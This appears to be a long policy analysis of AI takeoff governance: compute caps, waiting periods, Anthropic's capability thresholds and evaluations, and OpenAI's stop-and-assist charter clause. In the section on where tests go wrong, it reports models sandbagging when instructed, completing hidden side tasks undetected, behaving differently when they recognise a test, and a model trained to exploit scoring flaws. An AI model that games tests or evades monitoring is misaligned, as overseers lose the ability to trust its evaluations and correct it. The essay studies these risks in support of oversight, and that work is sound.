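The group's example is a cap on existential risk of about 1% per company per month. The group assumes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, that regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and that three companies share the remaining risk. The group admits that the cap is enormously high, noting that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

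A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months and about 60% after 30. To keep the total risk at a given level, a longer takeoff would need a lower monthly cap.

The risk cap depends on assessors who can put reliable numbers on events that have never happened. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use their judgement to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute shares are cruder, but they apply equally to everyone and breaches are easier to prove. In August the group still thought a well-run risk cap would be the best regime. By December, Lifland preferred limits on research computing to rules that block a model until its safety catches up.

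### How much time would limits on computing buy?

The group tested its compute shares in the AI Futures Model. It assumed that the shares took effect once AI had fully automated coding, and that safety research produced enough results that also helped capabilities to double the effective size of the 5% share left for capability research. Most of the extra time came while AI was still relatively weak. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the shares did at low levels of ability and slowed it more at high ones. The group considers extra time more valuable later, because the risk is greater then and more capable AI can help with safety research.

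In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) reduced the shares to a single cap on capability research. In its example, capability research's share of a company's computing power falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think that is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to establish a more durable agreement.

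A simple formula gives a feel for why a cap would act quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

The labour can come from people or from AI. Cutting the computing share from 64% to 15% while labour stayed the same would slow progress to about 52% of its previous rate. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips. If labour fell in the same proportion as computing, progress would slow to 23% of its previous rate.

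Tadepalli applies the model to METR's finding that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. A company whose researchers get more done has reason to buy them more chips, and those chips then cause some of the speed-up. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, which favours limiting computing power over limiting the use of AI.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled where extra computing power for safety research should come from. The AI Futures Project takes it from capability research, but Gan found that taking it from customers early in the takeoff could work nearly as well. Doing so reduced the risk of catastrophe to 51% if full-speed development carried a 75% risk, and to 14% if it carried a 25% risk. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered either figure by at most one more percentage point. These results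 assume limits on how much service customers may lose and how long any new capability may be delayed, and different limits might change them.

Gan also finds that writing a rule that fixes the shares before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless safety research also makes AI more capable. That exception could matter a great deal, because the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work.

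### Amodei's waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a speed limit rather than a pause, which he rejects as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might use it to build powerful AI first. After a company trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running out of control.

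Amodei would pair the waiting period with a conventional tripwire that blocks training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. According to *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay (Parekh, 2026), the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work from the start. Parekh reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

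The designs differ most in what sets them off and what ends them:

| Design | Trigger | Required action | What ends it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Government order | All computing power serves customers or stands idle | A rule that allows training is ready | Government |
| Compute shares | Full automation of coding, or earlier | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | An international agreement, if countries reach one | Government, using measurements of AI's abilities |
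| Nine-month rule | A model finishes training | The model may not help with AI research | Nine months pass | Government |
| Risk cap | Assessed risk exceeds the limit | Reduce the risk by any effective means | Assessed risk falls below the limit | Government, for example in response to China |
| Amodei's legal wait | A significantly more capable model finishes training | The model may not help improve future frontier models | 60 to 90 days pass | An agency may lengthen it |
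| Anthropic's experiment | A model that advances the frontier finishes training | The same, with safety and security work exempt | 14 days pass | Anthropic |

Both waiting periods in Amodei's essay depend on deciding whether a model is "significantly" better or advances the frontier. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger either one. Lifland's estimates of the delay assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

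### Is 14 days too short to matter?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that a takeoff would need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the point where the company could no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by 84 days in total, even if no progress happened during the waits. Häggström thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do, and wants Anthropic to stop altogether.

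Models of the waiting period suggest that Häggström's figure is too high. Research would continue during the wait with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Using the AI Futures Model, Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Lifland used the same model for earlier milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
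|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty, and they do not confirm one another because they all come from one model. They still fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. But Amodei is not relying on the waiting period alone, and the agency could extend it.

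Amodei argues for starting small because even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising. Anthropic has to decide when training ends, which models count and which work is capability research, and mistakes in these decisions do little harm while the wait is short. The AI Futures Project had made a similar argument in August. Its members disagreed about whether to slow down sharply straight away, but all wanted to begin a moderate slowdown to learn how to do it.

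Competition is the other reason. The Straits Times attributes the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic has adopted to pressure from investors and rivals. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days after each model, and Lifland's estimates are right, it could be five months behind by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work, enough for a leading company to fall behind its rivals. Waiting 14 days instead would put it about four weeks behind.

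The competitive argument explains why Anthropic does not unilaterally wait 90 days, but not why it chose 14 days over 30. The argument from practice is better, but only if Anthropic later lengthens the wait, which a voluntary experiment does not oblige it to do.

### A year of model generations

A small calculation makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that without a waiting period a company produces a better model every 60 days. On Häggström's assumption that research stops during the wait, the number of generations in a year is:

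365 ÷ (60 + days of waiting)

Research could continue during any of the proposed waiting periods, because the company could keep using older models. To account for this, suppose that each new generation doubles the research labour AI supplies and that computing power stays fixed. By the formula Tadepalli uses, research then runs at 68% of full speed (2^−0.55) with a model one generation old and at 47% with a model two generations old. Suppose also that new ideas get harder to find at a rate that keeps the interval between new models at 60 days when there is no wait. The table repeats both calculations for a company that would produce a new model every 30 days without a wait.

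| Generations in a year | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day interval, research stops during the wait | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 60-day interval, research continues with older models | 6.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 30-day interval, research stops during the wait | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 30-day interval, research continues with older models | 12.2 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

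If research continues at the 60-day pace, the 14-day wait sets the company back by less than half a generation a year, the 90-day wait by two generations, and the nine-month rule by more than three. Each 14-day wait delays the company by only about 4.5 days, because it keeps working at 68% speed during the wait. Over Häggström's six generations, the delay adds up to about 27 days, close to Lifland's four weeks, though the match depends on the assumed doubling.

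The waits have more effect when generations come faster. A 14-day wait removes 7% of the generations at the 60-day pace and 13% at the 30-day pace. The nine-month rule removes 54% and 68% at the same paces. In a real takeoff, the intervals between generations would probably shrink, so a fixed wait would slow progress more as it went on. But computing power would also grow, and none of these waits would limit it.

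That is one reason to combine a waiting period with a cap. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period brings longer-term benefits. But they think the two are close enough that if one is clearly more feasible, supporters should push for that one.

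### A waiting period needs computing records too

Although a waiting period covers only models and dates, compliance is hard to check, because a company could keep the new model off the chips that inspectors watch and run it on others. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that even a rule about internal use requires audited records of what all the company's chips are doing.

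The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to keep such records. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and how long it ran. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that do not. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would verify them.

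Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%. The consequences could be worse for a waiting period, because 6% of a leading company's chips could run many copies of a model still subject to the waiting period.

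## Could the crossing of a threshold be seen in time?

An auditor with the right records can check when a waiting period began, but someone has to infer from a model's performance in tests and at work when it crossed a capability threshold. Companies have found this much harder than they expected when they wrote their first rules.

### How companies judge a model

The cheapest test to run is a proxy test, which is far easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot answer questions about biological weapons could hardly coach an amateur through making one, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to. In 2024 Karnofsky therefore suggested backing up the easy tests with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one example, the model has to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. If it succeeded, no practical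 test could show that it lacked the dangerous ability, and Karnofsky thought its developer should then act as though the model had that ability.

In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, calls the reasoning behind these tests an "inability argument". The company claims that its model is safe because it cannot do something, rather than because safeguards would stop it. To support this, testers have to set harder and harder tasks until the model fails. Painter warns that companies can easily end up describing what they tried without establishing an upper limit on what the model can do.

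Once models pass the easy tests, companies rely on expert judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company decided the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. It decided this mainly because specialists who worked with the model found that it went along with badly framed questions and rarely produced new ideas.

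A company can also apply the safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. In the announcement of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says it did this when models had clearly approached a threshold and it could not tell whether they had passed it. This is cautious, but a company will keep doing it only while the required response is not too burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the policy's change log that ruling out the threshold for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the policy had required a halt instead, acting on the same doubt would have disrupted the company's work far more.

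### Where the tests go wrong

AI models quickly become too capable for the tests designed to measure them. METR spent months devising AI research tasks that take a skilled person a full working day, and Painter reported in 2025 that models already did about as well on them as people do in the first two hours. By September 2026, models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and the company no longer ran those tests on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial in biology to get a better answer than quick tests could give. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

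Anthropic also tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns. The model scored in the range the company associates with its higher risk tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show differences between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but the test can never trigger anything if a low score clears a model and a high score is treated as inconclusive.

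Some tests are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. If those tasks were unsolvable, a perfect model would score about 70% and appear to have room to improve.

A fair test can still miss an ability if the testers don't know how to draw it out. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But someone may find a better technique months after a test, and the model will then be able to do more than its developer believed when choosing its safeguards.

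A model might also underperform on purpose. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, states that models can sometimes do this when told to, but that the institute has no evidence of models trying it spontaneously. Anthropic found no case in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 either, although it rated the model among the most capable it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

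There is better evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarises an experiment on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. The model cheated significantly less when researchers presented the task as a test for cheating.

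Finally, a company may start using a model before it finishes testing. Anthropic now reviews models before wide internal use, but Mowshowitz notes that this review is much shorter than the pre-release review, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies on evidence from earlier versions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. A rule that required tests only before release would not have covered that model.

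### The threshold for automating AI research

All of these difficulties affect the threshold that matters most for a fast takeoff. In early 2026, Anthropic's test was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant task suites had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

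METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how weak this evidence was. Five of the 16 employees surveyed had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. The company said they had been thinking of another threshold or had since become more pessimistic about the model. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance would have been counted as ruling it out. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated research.

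Anthropic then moved from judging models by entry-level jobs to judging the pace of progress as a whole. By September, a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic took "dramatically" to mean at least a doubling.

In April, Anthropic had clarified that to cross the threshold, AI would have to double the rate at which overall capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The company said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. Five days later, it published a survey in which its technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at around fourfold, while the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. If the threshold had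 been a doubling of productivity and the staff were right, the model would have been well over it. METR suspects the staff's estimates were too high.

Anthropic's verdicts over the year were:

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic assessed | Verdict | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Not crossed | Survey of 16 staff |
| June | Mythos 5 | Well below human engineers | Capability trend, with METR's tests consistent |
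| July | Opus 5 | Not crossed | Similar research ability to Mythos 5 |
| August | Models in use by 15 July, including Model 2 | Low risk, with less confidence | Internal use, internal tests and measures of pace |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed | Internal use and measures of pace |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed, but uncertain | That model alone |
| 10 November | Anthropic's research as a whole | Crossed | Expected future models and overall pace |

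CoBench is probably the best of the newer tests. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%. In August, Model 2 scored 62.8%. But Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, lower than the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Mythos 5.1 later scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this work. Anthropic suggested that the score might be an artefact of the test, so it relied on its impression instead.

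Measures of pace are hard to read too. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% confidence interval from 158 to 169. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so the interval covers roughly seven months. Errors for neighbouring models are probably correlated, which would make the trend more reliable than any single score. Even so, Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and had not permanently increased the pace.

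Two months later, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, which suggested otherwise. A jump and a lasting acceleration look the same until several more models have appeared. Anthropic had warned in September that its indicators lagged and that it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration.

Anthropic said its most important evidence about Mythos 5.1 was that staff had used it extensively in their research and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. METR, which had ten working days to test the model, also found that it fell short of experts on the tasks that needed the most judgement. This evidence was sensible and probably better than any benchmark, but Anthropic found out whether the model could dangerously accelerate AI research by using it to do AI research.

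In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought it already had. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the wording in force since July, the company need only observe or expect a doubled pace that is plausibly due to automation. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This is compatible with Anthropic's statement the day before that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, since that statement covered only one model.

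### How far a model can get between tests

The safety margin that a trigger needs depends heavily on the testing schedule. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round three days late. Suppose a company tests every six months, each test takes six weeks, and the ability in question doubles every three months, as AI's efficiency at research recently did on one of TasteVal's measures. In the worst case, a model crosses the line just after a test begins. The company then learns of it seven and a half months later:

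growth = 2^(7.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 5.7

By then, its models are about 5.7 times as capable as the threshold allowed. If the crossing falls midway between two tests, they are 2.8 times as capable. To cover the worst case, the trigger would have to be set at about 18% of the dangerous level (1 ÷ 5.7). The table compares this with shorter intervals and with TasteVal's slower trend.

| Time between tests | Time to get a result | Growth, doubling every 3 months | Trigger needed | Growth, doubling every 14.6 months | Trigger needed |
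|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 5.7× | 18% | 1.4× | 70% |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 2.8× | 35% | 1.2× | 81% |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.4× | 71% | 1.1× | 93% |

These margins leave no time to act on the result, so a real one would have to be wider.

A company that assumes the wrong growth trend may restrict its models too early or detect the danger too late. If a company that tests every six months sets its trigger at 18% of the dangerous level and ability doubles only every 14.6 months, the restriction starts three years before its models reach that level. If it sets the trigger at 70% and ability doubles every three months, it may not find out until its models are at four times the dangerous level. Testing more often reduces both errors, so brief monthly checks are worthwhile even if thorough tests remain rare.

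The arithmetic also works only if someone can tell when a model has 18% of a dangerous ability. Anthropic's first policy had a similar margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" based on the scale of training. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it had no technique for predicting the buffer with confidence.

Anthropic's current threshold has a different kind of margin, because the company treats a doubled pace of progress as an early warning. Mowshowitz quotes its description of the danger: automated research compounds until AI gains the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in scale within a year. At the 2.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms that Bengio and colleagues estimated for 2023, a thousandfold gain would take about seven and a half years. A trigger at twice the ordinary pace is therefore set at about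 27% of the dangerous pace. If the pace of research doubled every three months, this margin would be enough for tests three months apart but not for tests six months apart. Growth in the supply of chips would shrink it further.

### Would anyone agree that the alarm had sounded?

A clear result is not much use if nobody accepts what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argued this in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He described a psychology experiment in which smoke poured into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing, apparently because each student saw that the others looked calm. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes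 it socially acceptable to leave. He expected no such signal for advanced AI. Experts disagree about which achievement would count, and even the people closest to a breakthrough can think it is decades away, so anyone waiting for general agreement would wait too long.

A published tripwire is meant to serve as the missing alarm. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it wrote that this had mostly not happened, because it was unsure whether models had crossed the threshold and so could make only a weak public case. That is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. But governments did respond to Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks, as Amodei has described, so a frightening demonstration can serve as an alarm to some extent.

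Some people who want a pause argue that AI has already crossed thresholds that should trigger one. In 2020, they say, a worried person writing an if-then commitment might plausibly have required developers to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close. They conclude that companies should act as if they had signed such commitments, and pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the safeguards are in place. Even if some crossings are debatable, they argue, a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

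The argument helps counter the temptation to stop caring about a line once a model has passed it. A few years ago, for example, a model that beat the best human scores on Anthropic's AI research task suites would probably have alarmed many people, but by 2026 such results no longer counted for much in the company's decisions. Anthropic had good reason to discount them, because Mythos 5.1 was excellent at tasks with a clear running score but still worse than experts at choosing what to do. The old tests had measured something easier than automating research. Lines imagined in hindsight have the same defect, since nobody had to check whether they corresponded to danger. A pause that ends only when researchers agree could also last indefinitely, if Yudkowsky is right that they rarely do.

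### Have thresholds become sharper?

In 2024, Karnofsky responded to such doubts by proposing to draw lines by educated guess and improve them. For AI research, this has partly worked. Anthropic started the year by asking 16 colleagues a vague question about entry-level jobs. By the end of the year, it had set a numerical threshold, shown outside evaluators much of its private data, and admitted that it had crossed the threshold. The November verdict was also less tied to the release of any one model, which makes internal models harder to overlook.

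But the improvements came while models were approaching the threshold, and the company that wanted to keep developing them chose the wording. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather companies kept to the old threshold even then, and had to meet a much higher bar before changing it.

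There is still no good limit eval for automated AI research. The obvious one would be to let a model run a research programme for several weeks, but that is the activity the threshold is supposed to guard against. Painter suggested basing some triggers on how people use models, or on reports of incidents. Companies can track usage and incidents continuously, which avoids the gap between tests, but this shows them what has already happened.

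Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" is the most promising solution to that delay because it lets a company act on a forecast before the measurements are clear, as Anthropic did in November. But a forecast is even more subjective than a staff survey. A company less willing to declare the threshold met could have predicted slower progress, and very few outsiders would have had the evidence to contradict it.

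## What did OpenAI promise about assisting a rival, and what became of it?

OpenAI's promise about rivals, its stop-and-assist clause, is part of its charter, a short statement of principles that the company published in April 2018.

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people, rather than just match them, at most economically valuable work.

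The promise fits OpenAI's mission, which the company wrote in the charter that it would also consider fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. But in the same document OpenAI committed to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it thought advocacy alone would achieve too little. It therefore promised to compete at the frontier and to stop competing once a careful rival was about to build AGI.

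### What the clause leaves open

Compared with the parts that a usable tripwire needs, the clause is mostly blank:

| Part of the rule | What the charter provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A suggestion: a better-than-even chance of success within two years |
| Safety margin | Up to two years, if the forecast is right |
| Test and schedule | None |
| Required action | Stop competing and start assisting, on terms to be agreed |
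| Who decides | Not stated, so in practice OpenAI |
| What ends it | Not stated |
| Who may change it | Not stated, so in practice OpenAI |

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of American competition law, Felstead (2025) notes that OpenAI defined neither a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project nor "close". Felstead thinks this lack of criteria is a more basic problem than the possibility that OpenAI might change its criteria later.

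Even the suggested trigger has two readings, which give very different results when several companies are close together. "Success" could mean building AGI first, or simply building it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, and four companies are equally likely to be first. Each then has a 20% chance of being first, well below the trigger of just over 50%. To reach it, one company would need more than five-eighths of the total chance. If "success" only means building AGI, all four companies could pass the trigger at once, and OpenAI would have no rule for choosing which to assist.

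The first reading fits a race with one clear leader. Under that reading, OpenAI would also have to give up less, because its own chance of winning would by then be below 50%.

### Would competition law allow it?

OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's consent, but it would need that consent to assist. Assistance might mean lending chips and researchers, handing over algorithms, or sharing safety methods. The clause was meant to leave time for precautions, but extra chips and researchers could bring AGI sooner unless the rival agreed to use them for safety.

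The need for consent also creates a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, applies only to agreements, so Felstead sees little risk if a company stops on its own. But if OpenAI and a rival agreed that OpenAI would withdraw and help, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually condemn without weighing any benefits. Felstead concludes only that the clause could raise antitrust issues, since much would depend on the facts. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, so a friendly federal government would not remove the risk.

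Felstead also examines a related scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which all developers pause when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If the developers relied only on a contract between themselves, the legal risk would be considerable. If an independent auditor applied objective tests, the developers would have a better argument that a court should weigh the benefits. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law. An auditor could strengthen the legal defence of the stop-and-assist clause in the same way, and would also make the judgement about the rival in OpenAI's place.

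Companies had little official guidance on this in 2026. The American authorities had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February they asked for comments on whether to issue new ones, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

### Who could hold OpenAI to it?

The charter also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares this sentence with Anthropic's promise to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's promise is in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that establishes the company, while OpenAI's is on a page of its website. A rival that wanted help would have little basis to sue over that page, since it would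 have no contract with OpenAI until the two agreed on terms.

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it wrote the charter. Its for-profit business came later and began as a subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). After the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

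The nonprofit Foundation still controls the new company under an agreement with California's attorney general, as even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, acknowledges. Gioino describes the change as the nonprofit giving up 74% of its control, but that figure refers to ownership. The company is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside investors' returns.

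Duties to investors would therefore not clearly forbid OpenAI from assisting a rival. According to the Report Card, the agreement and the law even require OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. But in October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, and they would have to decide whether to help a competitor at the company's expense. If the rival won, the Foundation's 26% stake in the company would probably also lose much of its value.

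State officials could put pressure on OpenAI, but the concessions they had negotiated did not include a promise to assist a rival. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists concessions on using charitable assets, prioritizing safety, and keeping OpenAI in California. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability whom Gioino quotes, thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable even for safety, because OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings.

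A contract would have made the promise harder to drop, though not permanent. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also had a term that depended on AGI, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. That arrangement appeared to end on 27 April 2026, as Willison noted at the time.

### Was the trigger met in 2026?

Anthropic was the obvious candidate for assistance. In September, Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). After that, OpenAI could not easily have denied that Anthropic was safety-conscious. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic the same week and accused both of acting irresponsibly. People who knew the companies well could disagree about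 whether Anthropic qualified.

Anthropic was also probably not close enough. In November it declared that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, but that threshold concerns the pace of progress, and crossing it does not show that AGI is near. The AI Futures Model's median date for superintelligence was mid-2030. AGI as the charter defines it would come earlier, and may or may not arrive within two years. Since the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic probably did not have a better-than-even chance of being first. On the looser reading, Anthropic had arguably met the trigger, but by the same argument OpenAI might have met it too.

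OpenAI kept competing. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). This did not break the promise, because the charter allows OpenAI to compete until a rival is close to AGI.

The two companies have found even much smaller forms of help difficult. In 2025 they ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that a further deal to test each other's models reached the contract stage and then collapsed.

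In a September interview, Fortune's editor-in-chief asked Altman why he did not get together with the heads of rival companies and make a plan for safety. Altman replied, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). A shared slowdown would require less of OpenAI than its charter does, because OpenAI could keep competing.

### Did OpenAI withdraw the charter?

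The charter's wording has not changed since at least March 2019, according to Willison. A copy of OpenAI's charter archived on 8 April 2026 still contained the clause.

On 26 April, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not repeat the promise to stop and assist, or mention the charter. In the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That is a reasonable guess about OpenAI's intentions, but the statement does not cancel the promise.

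The closest replacement for the promise is Altman's statement that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He doesn't specify what would trigger this collaboration, and he assumes that OpenAI will continue its own work afterwards.

OpenAI's charter page was still online on 24 June 2026, with the clause unchanged. By then, OpenAI (2026) had published a policy agenda in which it cited the "five core principles" from April, rather than the charter, as guiding its work.

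Altman also promised in April to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The clause was OpenAI's most unusual commitment, but the company has not explained how it fits with the new principles or, if it no longer applies, why the company dropped it.

### Would such a promise slow a race?

The case for the clause is that racing uses up the time that safety work needs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that hurried development gives researchers less time to study AI at each level of ability. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety and into making models more capable. The paper adds that knowing a system is unsafe is of little use if nobody can stop its release.

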